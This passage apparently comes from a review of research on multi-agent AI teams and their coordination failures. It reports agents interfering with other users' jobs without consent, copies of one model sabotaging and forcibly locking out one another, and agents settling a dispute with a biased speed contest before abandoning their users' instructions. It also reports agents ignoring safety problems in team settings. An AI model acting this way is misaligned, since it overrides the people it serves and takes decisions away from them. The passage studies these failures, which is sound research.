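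*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure tied more closely to results. Teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles attempt tasks in an online role-playing game, such as gathering materials and crafting a staff. The measure traces which actions made later ones possible and calculates what fraction of the team's effort contributed to the outcome. An agent that worked alone on a necessary part would get credit, while one that produced hundreds of abandoned changes would not. The best of the four models tested completed 52.0% of the tasks, but the method should stay interesting longer than this score because all four models were small or older.

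### Separate agents or one for everyone

The agents in the experiments above all worked on the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each serve a different user, with no built-in common goal. It compared a team in which every user has an agent with a single coordinator agent that serves every user. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of the scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

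In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models, and the budget is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their changes merged before a release but share one or two test machines. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone with a routine appointment has to move. In the last, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agents can send messages in all four.

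| Environment | What the score means | Separate agents: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | One coordinator: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |
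| Personal assistants | The user's particular request honoured | About half as often as with the coordinator | |

Models from OpenAI and Alibaba also took part in some of the environments, and they too generally did worse as separate agents.

Unlike the separate agents, the coordinator serves all the users, so it has no reason to favour one of them, and it reads every request in one place. The overall gap therefore doesn't show whether the separate agents failed because their users wanted different things or because they handled information badly. In the terms Sourbut and colleagues use for delegation games, the first would be a failure of collective alignment and the second a failure of collective capability.

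Results from the clinic help to separate the two. Each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call in half of the scenarios, and over several calls to different agents in the other half. When the facts came in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's team scored 92.8% and the coordinator scored 96.8%. When the facts were scattered, the team scored 56.9% and the coordinator scored 92.6%. The patients' interests conflicted in both halves, so most of the gap in the second half came from scattered information. By contrast, for 80% of the patients that Opus 5's team failed in the second half, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time.

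Letting agents message each other sometimes lowered their scores. In the clinic runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams scored 69.5% when they could send messages and 81.0% when they could not. The teams without messaging could still read the calendar and shared notes about patients, which apparently gave them enough information. On the shared budget, where agents had no such record, teams without messaging got only 7% and 2% of the possible value.

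Larger teams also left a higher proportion of their members idle. With the shared budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

The total score can hide how agents treat one another's users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score adds up the value of all finished jobs regardless of whose they were.

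#### Which fixes helped

Different environments needed different remedies. For the shared budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to create the most value overall. Claude teams of every size did better with a lead. With an explicit instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead also beat the coordinator at sizes four and eight, but not sixteen. In the merge queue, teams reached 97% of the best possible value when they had a lead, everyone knew the release manager's priorities, and the lead began by dropping the least important change. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the priorities.

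In the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents not to put off urgent patients by offering alternatives, to act on facts learned through another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Scores rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's.

The personal assistants had a problem like that of the two generals, because sending a message did not ensure that it arrived in time. In 94 to 99% of completed runs, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the final order, but the message had reached that agent's working context before it ordered in only 47 to 67% of runs. A check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of failed Sonnet 5 runs. Running them again without the check fixed 45.5% and 30.3%, and letting only a lead place the order did no better.

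The remedies act on different causes. A lead that maximises total value changes the group's objectives as well as its organisation, because none of the users' agents had that goal. The check on unread messages changed no agent's goal, so the additional runs it fixed had failed through poor coordination, even though the users' wishes partly conflicted.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and language models helped write the scenarios. Real users might notice a missing job, complain, or settle the matter among themselves. Claude models judged whether an agent had consent to interfere, and nobody checked those judgements against human judgements. The scores are more reliable because they come directly from records of what the agents did.

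A designated lead has also helped with safety. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on tasks that included building software for sepsis triage and a news recommender. Teams were less safe, largely because their members were less likely to check the whole system for problems and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they found. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Giving one agent responsibility for safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish safety requirements. More capable models showed no clear improvement. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

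### Copies of one model with conflicting instructions

The users in *Worse Together* mostly had room to compromise. Anthropic ran an experiment that left little room for it, giving three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

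With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to undo one another's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: truce, in which all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way; force, in which one agent shut the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; and runs that never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In some runs, agents gave up and refused to escalate further.

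The final count makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs one agent won by force before reversing this and making peace. Someone whose work depended on the program would also care about what happened in the hours before the truce. Anthropic concludes that its most capable models are not strictly better at resolving such conflicts, since they can also take forceful action sooner.

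A truce is cooperation between the agents, but it may not be what their principals want. In many truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which leaves the decision to the people who should make it. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead settled the conflict with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, though none of their users had agreed to it. The agent working in Rust proposed a test that looked neutral but that Rust would probably win, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions.

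The experiment is also good evidence that a common origin doesn't give agents a common goal. The three agents had the same training and presumably the same general values, yet a single line of instructions set them against each other. It is weaker evidence of how agents from different developers would interact, because only Claude models took part. Such agents might be quicker to suspect each other, or less likely to make the same move at the same time.

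Copies of the same model strongly tend to make the same move. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents that managed jobs on a system with limited capacity all tried to get ahead by checking it many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents in Anthropic's iterated Prisoner's Dilemma also all defected together. Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice and hurts when they need to take turns or divide up work, so results from copies could either overstate or understate how well mixed groups would do.

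### A thousand agents and one theorem

The largest of these teams, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in November 2026. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step, here in the language Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team took 28.7 hours, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) rounds to 30.

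Dozens of agents had first completed the task in September, with a researcher directing them. That took 11 days and about six billion tokens, the units of text that language models produce. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and did the same work twice, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could look up which statements were ready to prove. According to Anthropic, plain-language descriptions of each statement also made finished results easier to find and reuse.

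The November team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher steering it. The lead agent had instructions to divide the work, and its 999 helpers had instructions to expect assignments and ask if a task was unclear. All the agents could use a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The developers left the rest of the organisation to the agents, except that the lead received 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

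Several features of the task reduced how much the agents had to settle among themselves:

- **They had one goal.** The team had to prove 60 given statements, ending with the theorem itself. No user wanted a different theorem, so the agents had nothing to bargain over.
- **A computer could check the results.** An agent that needed another's result didn't have to trust whoever had proved it. The *CooperBench* agents had no comparable way to verify a partner's promises.
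- **The statements fixed how the parts fitted together.** Two agents could prove neighbouring statements by quite different methods, as long as each proved exactly what its statement said. The builders of the fantasy game had no such specification.
- **The database recorded who was doing what.** An agent could look up whether a task was taken instead of guessing or asking 999 others. This is a rough version of the shared memory that lets Halpern and Moses's processors know the same things.

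The failed attempts before September suggest that the last of these matters a lot, because those agents already had a common goal and results that a computer could check. Talking and hierarchy don't seem to be enough either, since the game-building swarms had a forum and some had a chief executive. But the model also changed between these experiments, and nobody has reported running the November team without its database, so the evidence for any one feature is suggestive at best.

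The agents also needed separate machines. When the developers ran 100 of them on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed this dependency on shared resources, so the agents no longer had to manage it.

The November team was about nine times faster than the September one, used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Not all of that improvement came from better teamwork, because the November team ran on a newer model and started with the 60 statements, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September team had already proved. The proof establishes that the team succeeded, but not how much of the 1,000 agents' effort was necessary or whether 200 agents could have done it.

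### More agents or more computing?

A team usually uses more computing than a single agent, so it may do better simply because it does more work. In Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software, a swarm of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm could also look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within those parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods would have found more than either alone.

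Studies that control the comparison more carefully find smaller benefits from teams. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, using the same model, tools and method of counting usage. On average across ten benchmarks, at most one of the six beat the single agent. The other five trailed it by 2.56 to 11.29 points and offered a worse balance of accuracy and expense. The model was GPT-4.1, which is old, and newer models may make better use of partners.

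Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two much newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on building software. In each team, a lead agent could hand parts of the task to other agents and combine their work. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four comparisons (two per model) showed a statistically significant difference in score. Vals AI points out that a developer could also spend the extra money on having a single agent reason for longer.

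The losses in *Worse Together* are harder to attribute to a lack of compute. Opus 5 teams that could send messages used about 3.4 billion tokens to run every MAMUBench scenario once, out of roughly 5.4 billion for all the arrangements. They still served their users worse than the coordinator, which used fewer tokens.
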